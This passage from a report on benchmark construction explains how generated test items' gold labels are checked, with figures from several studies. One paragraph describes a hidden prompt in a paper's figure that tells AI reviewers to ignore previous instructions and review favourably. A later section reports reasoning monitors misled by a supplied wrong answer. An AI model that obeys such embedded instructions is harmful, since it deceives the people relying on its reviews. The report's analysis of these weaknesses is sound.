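A builder can also take the reasoning from the paper itself. For each theorem in LiveMathematicianBench, published in April 2026 with 177 questions, a model extracts a proof sketch, which outlines the paper's argument without most of the technical detail. The generator then doesn't have to invent a proof of a research result, but the sketch can only be as informative as the text it comes from. In one published example, about a family of infinite groups, the sketch contains the names of the groups and a note that the paper's text gives no steps of the proof. People reviewed all the final questions but checked the quality of the sketches only in samples of about ten per type of theorem.

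The generator uses the sketches to write wrong options. If a proof depends on a particular condition or bound, changing that condition or bound gives an option that looks plausible. One theorem guarantees at least k/2 objects of a certain kind, and a wrong option raises this to (k + 1)/2. According to the benchmark's documentation, the larger number is impossible because the proof constructs the objects explicitly. But a construction that gives k/2 objects doesn't by itself show that there can't be more. So a derivation may support the correct option without showing that the others are wrong.

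The sketches also serve as hints. With them, GPT-5.4's score rose from 41.8% to 53.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rose from 43.5% to 57.1%. The benchmark's creators interpret this as evidence that models can use a high-level proof strategy. Some of the gain may instead come from sketches that contain part of the answer. In one question, the model must choose the strongest conclusion about a set of numbers that is either finite or eventually repeats in a regular pattern. One wrong option is that no procedure can always find where the pattern begins. The sketch mentions an algorithm that finds this point, so a model can reject that option without understanding the proof.

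### How much of the answer a derivation carries

An experiment at Argonne shows how much a derivation can reveal even without the final answer. Gokdemir and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 16,680 biology questions, then had it answer each one and explain its reasoning. They removed the final answers and stored the explanations in a searchable database. Smaller models then took the test with explanations from the database added to their prompts. For comparison, they also took it with passages from the original papers and with no help.

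The researchers repeated the experiment on 335 questions from a 2023 study guide for radiation oncologists, which experts had written. The database had no explanations written for these questions, so the models had to make do with explanations of other questions in the same field. The smallest model, TinyLlama, scored as follows:

| Text added to the prompt | Generated test | Expert exam |
|---|---|---|
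| None | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Passages from papers | 43.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1's reasoning | 71.0% | 31.9% |

The reasoning raised scores by 27.6 percentage points more than the passages did on the generated test, but by only 5.6 points more on the exam. The most likely reason is that an explanation of a particular question contains most of its answer. The format for these explanations included reasons for dismissing individual options, and a model that reads why six of the seven options are wrong can infer that the seventh is right. Likewise, anyone who reads that the absolute risk reduction is 0.03 and that the number needed to treat is 1 divided by it can calculate the missing answer, 33.3.

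TinyLlama's starting exam score of 8.9% is lower than guessing would normally earn on a multiple-choice exam, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of its improvement may come from following the format better. Other models' scores also show that the explanations contained some knowledge useful elsewhere. SmolLM3's exam score rose from 37.7% to 77.2% with the explanations, although the passages alone had already raised it to 70.6%. But Llama 3 8B's score fell from 66.5% to 54.2% when it received the explanations.

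Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied where in a derivation the answer becomes available. They divided derivations from stronger models into ten parts and gave weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. When models had to answer immediately on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the text contained the answer, partly because the models already knew some of the material.

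The result for mathematics changed when the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves. On AIME, 88.1% of their first successes then came before the answer appeared. Deleting the last line of a derivation therefore hides the label only from a solver that can't finish the calculation. A builder who wants to keep the gold labels secret also has to withhold the derivations.

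## Checking an answer against the paper

The easiest way to test a gold label is to compare it with its source paper, because the checker only has to read a text and decide whether it supports the answer, without solving the problem. Benchmark builders use text matching, ask a model for a judgement, or measure how the text changes a model's confidence in the answer. Text matching is the weakest of these methods because it ignores the answer.

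### Matching quotations to the text

In *YourBench*, the generator must provide a question, an answer and one or more exact quotations that support the answer. It receives a passage and a summary of the whole document. The summary helps when the passage is, for example, a table with no explanation. For questions that combine facts, the generator receives several passages that the software picks at random from the document. Several models write questions about the same material, since each tends to ask about different things.

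A program then looks for each citation in the passage. For a citation c, it calculates

match(c) = 100 × max over s of [2 × L(c, s) / (|c| + |s|)]

Here s is any stretch of the passage, |c| and |s| are lengths in characters, and L(c, s) is the number of characters that c and s share in the same order. A word-for-word quotation scores 100. The program averages the scores of an item's citations and keeps the item if the average is above 85. An item without citations scores 0.

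The software then merges near-duplicate questions. It keeps one from each group and weights it by the group's size, so a point that many questions covered counts for more in the final score. If the question it keeps has a wrong label, that error also counts for more.

The threshold allows for small copying errors, such as a missing comma, but a small error can also change the meaning. Suppose the paper in the clinical example contains the words "9% of patients on the drug had a heart attack", and the generator quotes them with 19% instead of 9%. Of the quotation's 46 characters, 45 match, so it scores 2 × 45 / 91, or 99 out of 100. Averaging can also hide a bad citation. Two perfect quotations and a third that scores 60 average 87, so the item passes.

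The more serious weakness is that the program compares the citations only with the passage, so an item with a genuine quotation and an unrelated answer scores 100.

### What the 85% figure covers

*YourBench* also reports a human review of 2,000 questions that 26 models wrote about recent documents from areas such as law, medicine, sport and news. Three of the 20 trained annotators rated each question, which counted as valid if a majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the source alone. After filtering, about 85% of questions were valid on average, with o3-mini reaching 96% and Qwen2.5 32B 81%. The questions from o3-mini were also the least diverse, so choosing a generator for its validity score alone may produce a narrow benchmark.

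The 85% result doesn't measure how many answers were correct. The annotators could see the stored answer and its citations, but they didn't have to judge whether the answer was right. The closest criterion, which appears in only one of the two descriptions of the review, was whether the citations answered the question. A clear, answerable question with a wrong stored answer could therefore count as valid. The annotators also rejected questions that needed outside knowledge, and some of those probably had correct answers. The share of correct answers could therefore be higher or lower than 85%.

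### Asking a model whether the passage supports the answer

A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. Some models are built only to recognize entailment, but a benchmark builder can also ask a general language model whether a passage entails an answer. An entailment check compares the answer with the passage, so it can catch a genuine quotation attached to an unrelated answer.

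*ResearchGPT* (2025) describes a large-scale check of this kind. The researchers collected 14,474 computer science papers and had a model write questions about them. For each question, a search tool found relevant passages, and a model used them to write an answer. This produced about 600,000 question-answer pairs. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether each pair was coherent and factually consistent, and around 100,000 pairs remained after this filtering.

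Rejecting five pairs out of six shows that the judge was strict, but not that it was accurate. Some of the 500,000 rejected pairs may have been sound, and some of those it kept may be wrong. *ResearchGPT* also describes answering from retrieved passages as "ensuring factual correctness", which is too strong. The passages make the generator less likely to invent an answer, but it can still misread them.

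A model that reads a paper may also read instructions hidden in it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a prompt instructing any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. Nick Brown found it in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. That prompt probably wouldn't affect a judgement about a single test item, but a different one could.

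### Measuring the change in probability

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ScIRGen*, used a check that doesn't require a verdict from a model. They generated 61,376 question-answer pairs about geoscience from descriptions of datasets and from papers related to them. About three quarters of the answers are long, averaging 57 words, so a program can't simply look for them in the text. Instead, the filter compares how likely a model is to produce the stored answer with and without the source:

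Δ = P(a | q, d) − P(a | q)

Here q is the question, a is the stored answer and d is the source text. The filter keeps the item if Δ is greater than 0. Lin and colleagues call Δ a perplexity shift. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so it falls as the probability of the text rises.

Suppose the question is what share of the placebo patients had a heart attack, and the stored answer is 12%. A model might give this answer a probability of 0.03 without the paper and 0.95 with it, so Δ is 0.92 and the item passes. If the stored answer were 15%, the paper would probably lower that answer's probability, and the filter would reject the item.

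To test the filter, Lin and colleagues had experts judge whether the source supported each of 100 generated answers. They compared the results with those of two models asked to judge the answers directly. In the table, precision is the share of the kept answers that the experts considered supported, and recall is the share of all supported answers that the filter kept.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
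|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Probability shift | 0.95 | 0.71 |

These rates imply that the probability filter kept about 64 answers, three of them unsupported, while GPT-4 kept about 47, five of them unsupported. A difference of two unsupported answers could easily be chance. The difference in recall is more convincing, since GPT-4 threw away about half of the supported answers and the probability filter threw away 29%. Both judges are old models, but a current one might do better. The probability filter also takes little compute, though it needs a model whose output probabilities the builder can read.

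The filter may reject a good item if the model already knows the answer, because the answer's probability is then high without the source and has little room to rise. The filter also measures only the stored answer's probability, so it can keep an answer whose probability rises slightly even if the source makes a different answer far more likely.

### When the inputs are right and the answer is wrong

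In the clinical example, the generator stored 4 as the number needed to treat instead of 34. The item can still pass every one of these checks:

- **Matching quotations.** The generator quotes the two event rates, 12% and 9%, word for word. The citations score 100.
- **Asking a model.** The judge may find both rates in the paper, see that the drug did cut the risk by 25% in relative terms, and accept the item. If it repeats the calculation properly it will get 34, but by then it is checking the derivation as well as the source.
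- **Measuring probability.** Suppose the model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.01 without the paper. With the event rates in view, it gives 34 a probability of 0.90 and 4 a probability of 0.05, because the mistake is a common one. Δ is 0.04, and the filter keeps the wrong answer.

The correct label, 34, could also fail, because the paper doesn't state it.

If a label was derived from the paper, a source check can confirm the inputs but not the result, so the builder also has to check the derivation. A source check is enough to show that the paper supports a copied label, as long as it also covers the conditions in the question. RealMath's permutation question, for example, had lost the word "shallow".

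### Supported answers and true answers

Even a perfect check against the paper shows only whether the paper supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. The paper may be wrong, or it may not contain the evidence for a true answer.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied how often automatic checkers confuse the two. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference answer is "Shakespeare". A model answers that it was Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon. The birthplace is true, but the reference doesn't mention it. The researchers define two tests, which give different results here:

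- An answer is **unfaithful** if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support.
- An answer is **factually wrong** if it contains any claim that contradicts the reference, or any specific claim that is untrue.

They had three small models each answer the same 300 questions from three general-knowledge datasets, giving 900 answers. One person labelled every answer as factually right or wrong, consulting outside sources where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (κ = 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first person labelled 499 answers right and 401 wrong.

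The researchers then gave the answers to seven language models. Each judged them once with a prompt about support from the reference and once with a prompt about factual correctness. Adding up the results for three of the judges gives these totals:

| Judge | Prompt | Right answers rejected (of 499) | Wrong answers accepted (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 |
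| GPT-5-mini | Support | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected about three quarters of the right answers, and a specialized entailment model rejected 468 of the 499. Extra detail in the answers explains much of this. When the researchers removed it from one set, the judge's rejection rate for right answers fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The prompt's criterion mattered more than its wording. In tests with GPT-5-mini, a longer, more structured prompt about support brought no detectable improvement, and a short prompt about correctness worked about as well as a long one.

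Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much the same with either prompt, and the experiments don't show why. It was apparently less likely to treat a missing detail as a hallucination. A builder can't assume that two capable judges will apply the same instruction the same way.

Valjakka and colleagues treat the rejected right answers as measurement errors, which they are if the aim is to count hallucinations. But for a benchmark builder, a wrong gold label does more harm than a discarded correct one, because a generator can always write more items. GPT-5.4 accepted 122 answers with the support prompt, of which 3% were wrong, and 470 with the correctness prompt, of which 10% were wrong. The stricter support prompt looks better for an answer key, as long as there are plenty of candidates. It would favour short copied labels, though, since many correct derived labels would fail it.

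The comparison also depends on the reference answers being right. They came from established datasets, and most were probably correct. The study wasn't designed to show what happens when the source is wrong. An answer that repeats the source's error would pass a strict support test.

### Errors in the papers

If a paper states a false theorem and the generator copies it accurately, the gold label is false, and comparing it with the paper can't reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues expect few such errors in RealMath but don't measure how many there are. They reviewed by hand the 633 items that their filters had accepted from mathematics papers, and about 6% fell short of their quality criteria. That percentage describes the quality of the items and gives little indication of how many of the theorems are false.

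They also regard some ambiguity in the papers as an advantage, because real mathematics is ambiguous too. This makes sense if the aim is to see how a model handles unclear text, but it makes less sense when the benchmark has a single gold label, since a model that chooses another reasonable reading gets no credit.

For ArXivMath, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview searches the internet for other work by a paper's authors in the same area because, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, papers by non-experts are more likely to contain errors or badly specified problems. This is a reasonable way to make such flaws less likely, but experts make mistakes too, and the rule can exclude a correct paper by a newcomer. The rule against papers that mention help from AI is also limited, because it depends on authors disclosing that help.

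Errors can spread between papers. For example, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements among other changes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

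Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only errors that were serious enough for withdrawal and were found within a day. It also isn't directly a rate of wrong gold labels, because a label copied from a true theorem is correct even if the proof has a gap. If the theorem's statement has to be corrected, though, the copied label may be wrong. All three withdrawals came from one wrong sign, so a builder who had taken one question from each paper could have ended up with three wrong labels. Neither RealMath nor ArXivMath would have collected these manuscripts, since OpenAI posted them on the code-hosting site GitHub, but an arXiv preprint can have the same kinds of errors.

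Other sciences have a similar problem. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch reports that one paper in 277 had such a reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A false reference matters when a generator writes a question from a paper's summary of earlier research, because the paper may then support an answer that no evidence exists for. The paper's own results can still be correct.

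Models don't reliably notice when a journal has retracted a paper. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. ChatGPT, then running on the older GPT-4o model, referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A benchmark builder can look up a paper's status directly, but a journal may retract the paper after the benchmark is published. If each item lists its source, the builder can check again later and remove questions based on retracted papers.

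## Checking the derivation step by step

A source check can confirm the numbers used to derive a label, but a checker has to read the derivation to find out whether the label follows from those numbers. Checkers usually do this by looking for the first false step.

### The first false step

Software first splits the derivation into steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) joins any step shorter than 12 tokens to the next one, so each piece is long enough to judge. For each step, a model receives the problem and the whole derivation, but must judge the step only by whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The checker returns the number of the first false step, or −1 if it finds none.

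The bad derivation of the number needed to treat has five steps:

1. In the trial, 12% of placebo patients and 9% of drug patients had a heart attack.
2. The difference is 0.03.
3. Dividing by the placebo rate gives a relative risk reduction of 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25.
4. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the relative risk reduction.
5. 1 / 0.25 = 4.

Step 4 is the first false step, because the formula needs the absolute reduction. Step 3 is true, although the calculation doesn't need it. Step 5 is not clearly right or wrong, because its arithmetic is correct but its result is not the number needed to treat. Checkers stop at the first error to avoid judging steps like this, and the dataset in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) leaves out everything after the first false step for the same reason.

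Researchers differ on when a step counts as wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow the rules of mathematics competitions, where a step also fails if it relies on a result without properly justifying it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) accept a plausible claim without a proof, but they count a false claim as an error even if the solution corrects it later. The second rule is probably enough for a benchmark that grades only final answers, since a missing justification does no harm if the claim is true. But errors can easily go unnoticed where a justification is missing.

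### How often checkers find it

Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 solve 80 competition problems. Mathematical experts then spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The best of 29 checkers, GPT-5, scored 70.6% when asked for the first false step. This score is the average of its accuracy on error-free solutions and its accuracy at finding the first false step in flawed ones. It rose to 76.7% when GPT-5 had to label every step and a program selected the first one marked wrong. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 66.1%.

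The weakest checkers marked nearly every step correct, so a builder who looked only at how many items passed would conclude that the benchmark was clean. Letting a checker reason longer helped, but taking a majority vote among many quick checks by the same small model did not.

Missing steps are especially hard to notice. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution draws a conclusion from two facts but omits the rule that connects them. A formal verifier, a program that accepts only steps the stated rules allow, rejected the solution. The model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves. The prompt can make a large difference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested checkers on reasoning about images. They detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the types of error to look for. With both prompts, they wrongly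 flagged 20% of the sound chains of reasoning. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they detected 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

Another approach is to rewrite the derivation before checking it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model divide a proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. In one competition solution, an early result is that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later step treats this as if it meant that all the non-zero members had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The rewritten version places the early result next to the step that misuses it, and the checker caught the error.

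The method also helped with research mathematics. With it, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that expert referees had reported in 16 AI-written proofs, compared with 54% when it read each proof whole. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 arXiv papers with 109 errors that the authors later corrected. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of those errors after eight runs.

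### Repair, regenerate or discard

Once a checker finds a false step, the builder can repair the derivation from that point. *SAFE* (2026) does this for questions that chain facts together. In one case, the reasoning gave a date of death before establishing who had directed the film. The checker flagged the missing step, and the model rewrote the argument from there.

A repair can also start in the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where a mistake becomes visible from the step where it began. In the clinical example, a checker might notice only at the end that the value 4 is implausibly low. Changing only that value would leave the wrong formula in step 4.

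When Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*, two teams of experts independently corrected the problem first, then the solution and then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. They also corrected faulty derivations that ended in a right answer, although such faults don't affect scores in the usual evaluation, which uses only the question and the final answer. A builder who doesn't publish the derivations or use them for partial credit could leave such faults uncorrected, but only after confirming the answer in some other way.

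Regenerating the item is often simpler than repairing it, and the new attempt doesn't inherit the old text. Discarding it is simpler still. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) generated questions from Canadian federal statutes and had a separate model score the answers on four qualities, including whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. They removed any item that scored 2 or below on any quality. However, the model judged only a sample, and the unjudged items stayed in the dataset of 1,915.

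Discarding questions can also make a benchmark easier. Yuan and colleagues had the model Qwen-Plus judge questions from MATH, an established dataset whose answers they assumed to be correct. Harder questions needed longer analyses and got lower marks, and the researchers concluded that the added length gave the model more chances to make a mistake. A filter based on such a judge would remove too many hard questions, even ones with correct answers.

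### Checking while writing

BenchMaker's generator checks each part of an item as soon as it has drafted it, which Yuan and colleagues call stepwise self-correction. If it finds an error, it goes back to the beginning.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding their techniques one at a time to a plain prompt, using GPT-4o mini to generate mathematics questions. They had Qwen-Plus score each item for faithfulness, meaning that the question is well defined and its answer is correct. They then adjusted the scores for the length of the judge's analysis and scaled them so that the human-written benchmark scored 1.

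| Version | Faithfulness | Models' error rate on the hardest questions | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.665 | 63.5% | 0.17 |
| With methods for more varied questions | 0.623 | 62.8% | 0.20 |
| With stepwise self-correction as well | 0.924 | 55.7% | 0.23 |

Self-correction had by far the largest effect on faithfulness and added about two seconds per item. The questions also seemed to become easier, since the models' error rate on the hardest ones fell by about seven percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that many of the earlier "errors" were correct answers marked against wrong labels. That is plausible, but restarting after every detected error may also favour simple questions, which are easier to write without mistakes, and the ablation can't separate these two explanations.

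The faithfulness score of 0.924 came from a judge model that was instructed to follow the reasoning, not to solve the problem itself. Both the generator and the judge could miss a plausible false step in a derivation, so the score doesn't mean that 92.4% of the labels are correct.

Yuan and colleagues had also tried checking whole items after generation. The same model judged each item and revised those it considered faulty. This brought minor improvements in mathematics and little benefit on the broader subjects of MMLU-Pro. They don't explain the difference. A checker that sees a finished answer together with an argument for it may be inclined to accept both.

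### Checkers with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much a known answer influences a checker. They chose 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, corrected any wrong reference answers, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve every question in numbered steps. They did not insert any errors into the resulting 237 solutions.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 debated the labels for all 237 with GPT-5.5, which had written 79 of the solutions itself. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases. When both reported an error, they named the same step only 51.4% of the time, so the exact location of an error is partly a matter of judgement. The final labels divide the solutions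 into three groups:

- 130 have a correct answer and sound reasoning.
- 83 have a wrong answer.
- 24 have a correct answer but contain a false step.

Eight models, from the small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then looked for the first false step under several conditions. They saw the solution with no reference answer, with the correct answer described as unverified, or with the same answer described as known to be correct. In another condition, they gave a verdict before seeing the answer and could revise it afterward. In a final test, they saw the solution one step at a time, without the answer.

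Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how often the checkers flagged a flawed solution and named the step with the error.

| What the checker saw | Balanced accuracy | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
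| Answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Answer described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Own verdict first, then the answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796, but a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the reference would score (83/107 + 1) / 2 = 0.888. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, but it would miss all 24 hidden errors.

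The checkers' improvement followed much the same pattern. When they were given the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with a hidden error, the share changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). This is no evidence that detection improved, but 24 cases are too few to show that it got worse. The prompt had warned the checkers that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

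Most of the hidden errors were minor. In 22 of the 24 solutions, the model corrected the error later, made it in a side remark, or reached a result that the error didn't change. In the other two, the model got the right answer by luck. In one of these, it had to determine whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

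### Certifying a wrong answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ in other ways from solutions with hidden errors, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they kept the same solutions and changed only the reference answer. They tested seven of the eight checkers.

The researchers told the checkers that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 0.659 lower than when they had the true answer and 0.389 lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker working without a reference answer had found the exact false step. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the checker passed the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when it had the true answer.

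They then took 50 sound solutions and, for each, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker reported a nonexistent error in a step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion.

Better checkers were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong solutions when given no reference answer, but only 19% when told in the prompt that their conclusions were correct.

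*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) documents a similar effect in judging how AI agents use software tools. It reports 1,322 cases in which a judge scored an attempt too high when given a reference solution, but about right or lower without it. In the cases described in detail, the judge approved a faulty sequence of actions because it seemed logical given the reference.

Yeadon and colleagues studied the monitoring of AI reasoning, not the cleaning of generated benchmarks, so applying their findings here is an inference. The same model usually writes both the derivation and the gold label for a generated item, so the two nearly always match. If the label is wrong and a builder gives it to the checker as the correct answer, the checker is in the same position as those in the study that were told a wrong conclusion was correct. It may only test whether the derivation agrees with the label, and miss the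 bad step that led to both. In the clinical example, the derivation ends in 4 and the prompt gives 4 as correct, so the checker has less reason to question the formula.

### Hiding the gold label

The obvious remedy is to withhold the gold label from the checker. The derivation can keep its last line as long as nothing in the prompt presents that line as correct. The solutions kept theirs when Yeadon and colleagues withheld the reference answer.

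When the correct answer was hidden, the eight checkers wrongly flagged 35% of the sound solutions on average, compared with 24% when they had it, and they identified the right step less often. But the comparison assumes an answer known to be correct, which a builder who is still checking the gold label doesn't have.

The number of sound derivations thrown out also depends heavily on the checker. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 derivations are flawed. A checker with the average rates measured without an answer would catch 62 of the flawed ones and throw out about 310 sound ones, leaving a set that is 6% flawed. At Fable 5's rates, it would catch 73 and throw out about 35, leaving 3% flawed. These figures come from physics problems and would differ for other subjects, but they suggest that a strong checker can work without the label and throw out few sound derivations.

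A builder might instead show the label with a warning that it could be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a small test in which a supplied record misled judges deciding whether documents were up to date. After a warning about the record, three of the four judges caught most or all of the errors they had missed, but their false alarms also returned to about the same level as without the record. The warning seems to have made them stop using the record rather than weigh it more carefully, so a builder may gain little by showing the label at all.

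Checkers were best at naming the right step when they were asked for a verdict first and then shown the answer. This method also led them to withdraw some correct objections to solutions with hidden errors. A builder who uses it should keep the first verdict on record rather than replace it with the second.

Xu and colleagues use a related rule for legal questions with a single correct outcome. Their checker must work through the statute and reach its own outcome before it reads the answer's conclusion. This is safest if the software withholds the conclusion until the checker has given its outcome, because telling the checker to wait doesn't hide a conclusion that is already in the prompt.

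Showing the checker one step at a time hides even the derivation's own conclusion, but it gave the worst results in the experiment. One reason is that false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, it will reject about 22% of sound derivations with 12 steps.

### What a valid derivation can't show

A derivation can be valid at every step and still give a wrong label if it starts from a misreading of the paper. Suppose the paper's rates of 12% and 9% cover five years, but the generator treats them as one-year rates. The later steps correctly give 34, but that is the number of patients who must take the drug for five years, not for one year. A checker that sees only the question and the derivation can't catch this error, because it has to compare the first step with the paper.

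The derivation may also be valid but answer a different question. RealMath's example question was missing the word "shallow", so a valid proof of the formula for shallow permutations would not answer it. In their tests on AI-written proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check for this, in which a model compares the statement the proof sets out to establish with the assigned problem before looking for errors.

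The question itself can be faulty. Zhai and colleagues judge the problem, the answer and the derivation separately, and the defects they list for problems include false premises and missing conditions. In one chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses made the stated relation between a protein and a lipid impossible to satisfy, so no derivation could be sound until the experts corrected the question.

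A valid derivation also doesn't show that its answer is the only one. It can prove that methane fits a chain of clues without ruling out ethanol. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the calculation needs a maximum number of load cycles, which the question doesn't specify. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. Both values lead to valid derivations, but a model that chooses 1 million gets no credit.

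## Solving the question again and comparing answers

Benchmark builders often give models only the question, have them solve it again, and compare the results with the gold label, because a checker that reads the original derivation may repeat its mistakes.

### How an agreement filter works

The usual method is to ask a model for several solutions, each in a fresh session, and take the most common final answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. The agreement filter keeps the item if that answer matches the gold label. A stricter version requires every solution to match.

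In the clinical example, the stored label is 4 and the correct answer is 34. Suppose five new solutions give 34, 34, 4, 34 and 34. The majority answer is 34, which doesn't match the label, so the filter rejects the item. But if the solver confuses the two kinds of risk reduction as readily as the generator did, the answers might be 4, 4, 34, 4 and 4, and the filter would keep the wrong label.

Voting among several solutions makes an answer more stable, but not always more accurate. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among five solutions is right about 84% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports both effects in two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for a Qwen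 model and on 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few problems rose a lot. In a filter, extra votes help where the solver is usually right, but they also make a common mistake more likely to win.

### How much error remains

Let e be the share of labels that are wrong before filtering. Let s be the probability that the filter keeps an item with a wrong label, and k the probability that it keeps an item with a right one. Of all the items, a share es is wrong and stays in, and a share (1 − e)k is right and stays in, so

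remaining error = es / (es + (1 − e)k)

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 items, 15% of them with wrong labels, and the filter keeps 85% of the right ones:

| s | Wrong labels kept | Right labels kept | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75 | 7,225 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 7,225 | 11.1% |
| 0.85 | 1,275 | 7,225 | 15.0% |

The first filter keeps 73% of the items and the second keeps 81%, so a builder who compared only how many items each keeps might prefer the worse filter.

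The ratio of wrong to right labels among those kept is e/(1 − e) × s/k. The filter therefore multiplies the odds of a wrong label by s/k, and when s equals k, it shrinks the benchmark without changing the error rate. On difficult questions, the filter can raise the error rate, for example from 15% to 21% if solvers reach only 40% of the right labels but repeat 60% of the generator's mistakes.

To match a wrong label, a solver has to get the question wrong and give the same wrong answer. If solvers fail on 70% of the questions that the generator got wrong, and 60% of those failures give the generator's answer, s is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the remaining error is 8%. How often the wrong answers match depends partly on the answer format. With four options, two models that each pick a wrong option at random will agree a third of the time, while two random errors in a long formula will almost never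 match.

### Comparing the two derivations

When the majority answer conflicts with the label, the simplest response is to discard the item. BenchMaker instead has the model compare the derivation stored with the label to the one behind the majority answer, then choose which derivation and label to keep. Yuan and colleagues call this conflict-guided contrastive discrimination. They chose it because earlier research had found that models are poor at judging their own answers to hard questions, and that model judges are more accurate when they compare two answers than when they grade one. In the prompt for comparing candidates, they tell the model not to favour the longer one and allow it to report that no option is correct or that several are.

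Solving each question again and comparing the answers raised the faithfulness score in the mathematics test from 0.924 to 1.019, on a scale where the human-written benchmark scores 1, and added about seven seconds per item. A score above 1 doesn't show that the labels were better than the human ones, because the judge was a model. The score fell back to 0.930 in the complete system, which is also designed to make the questions harder.

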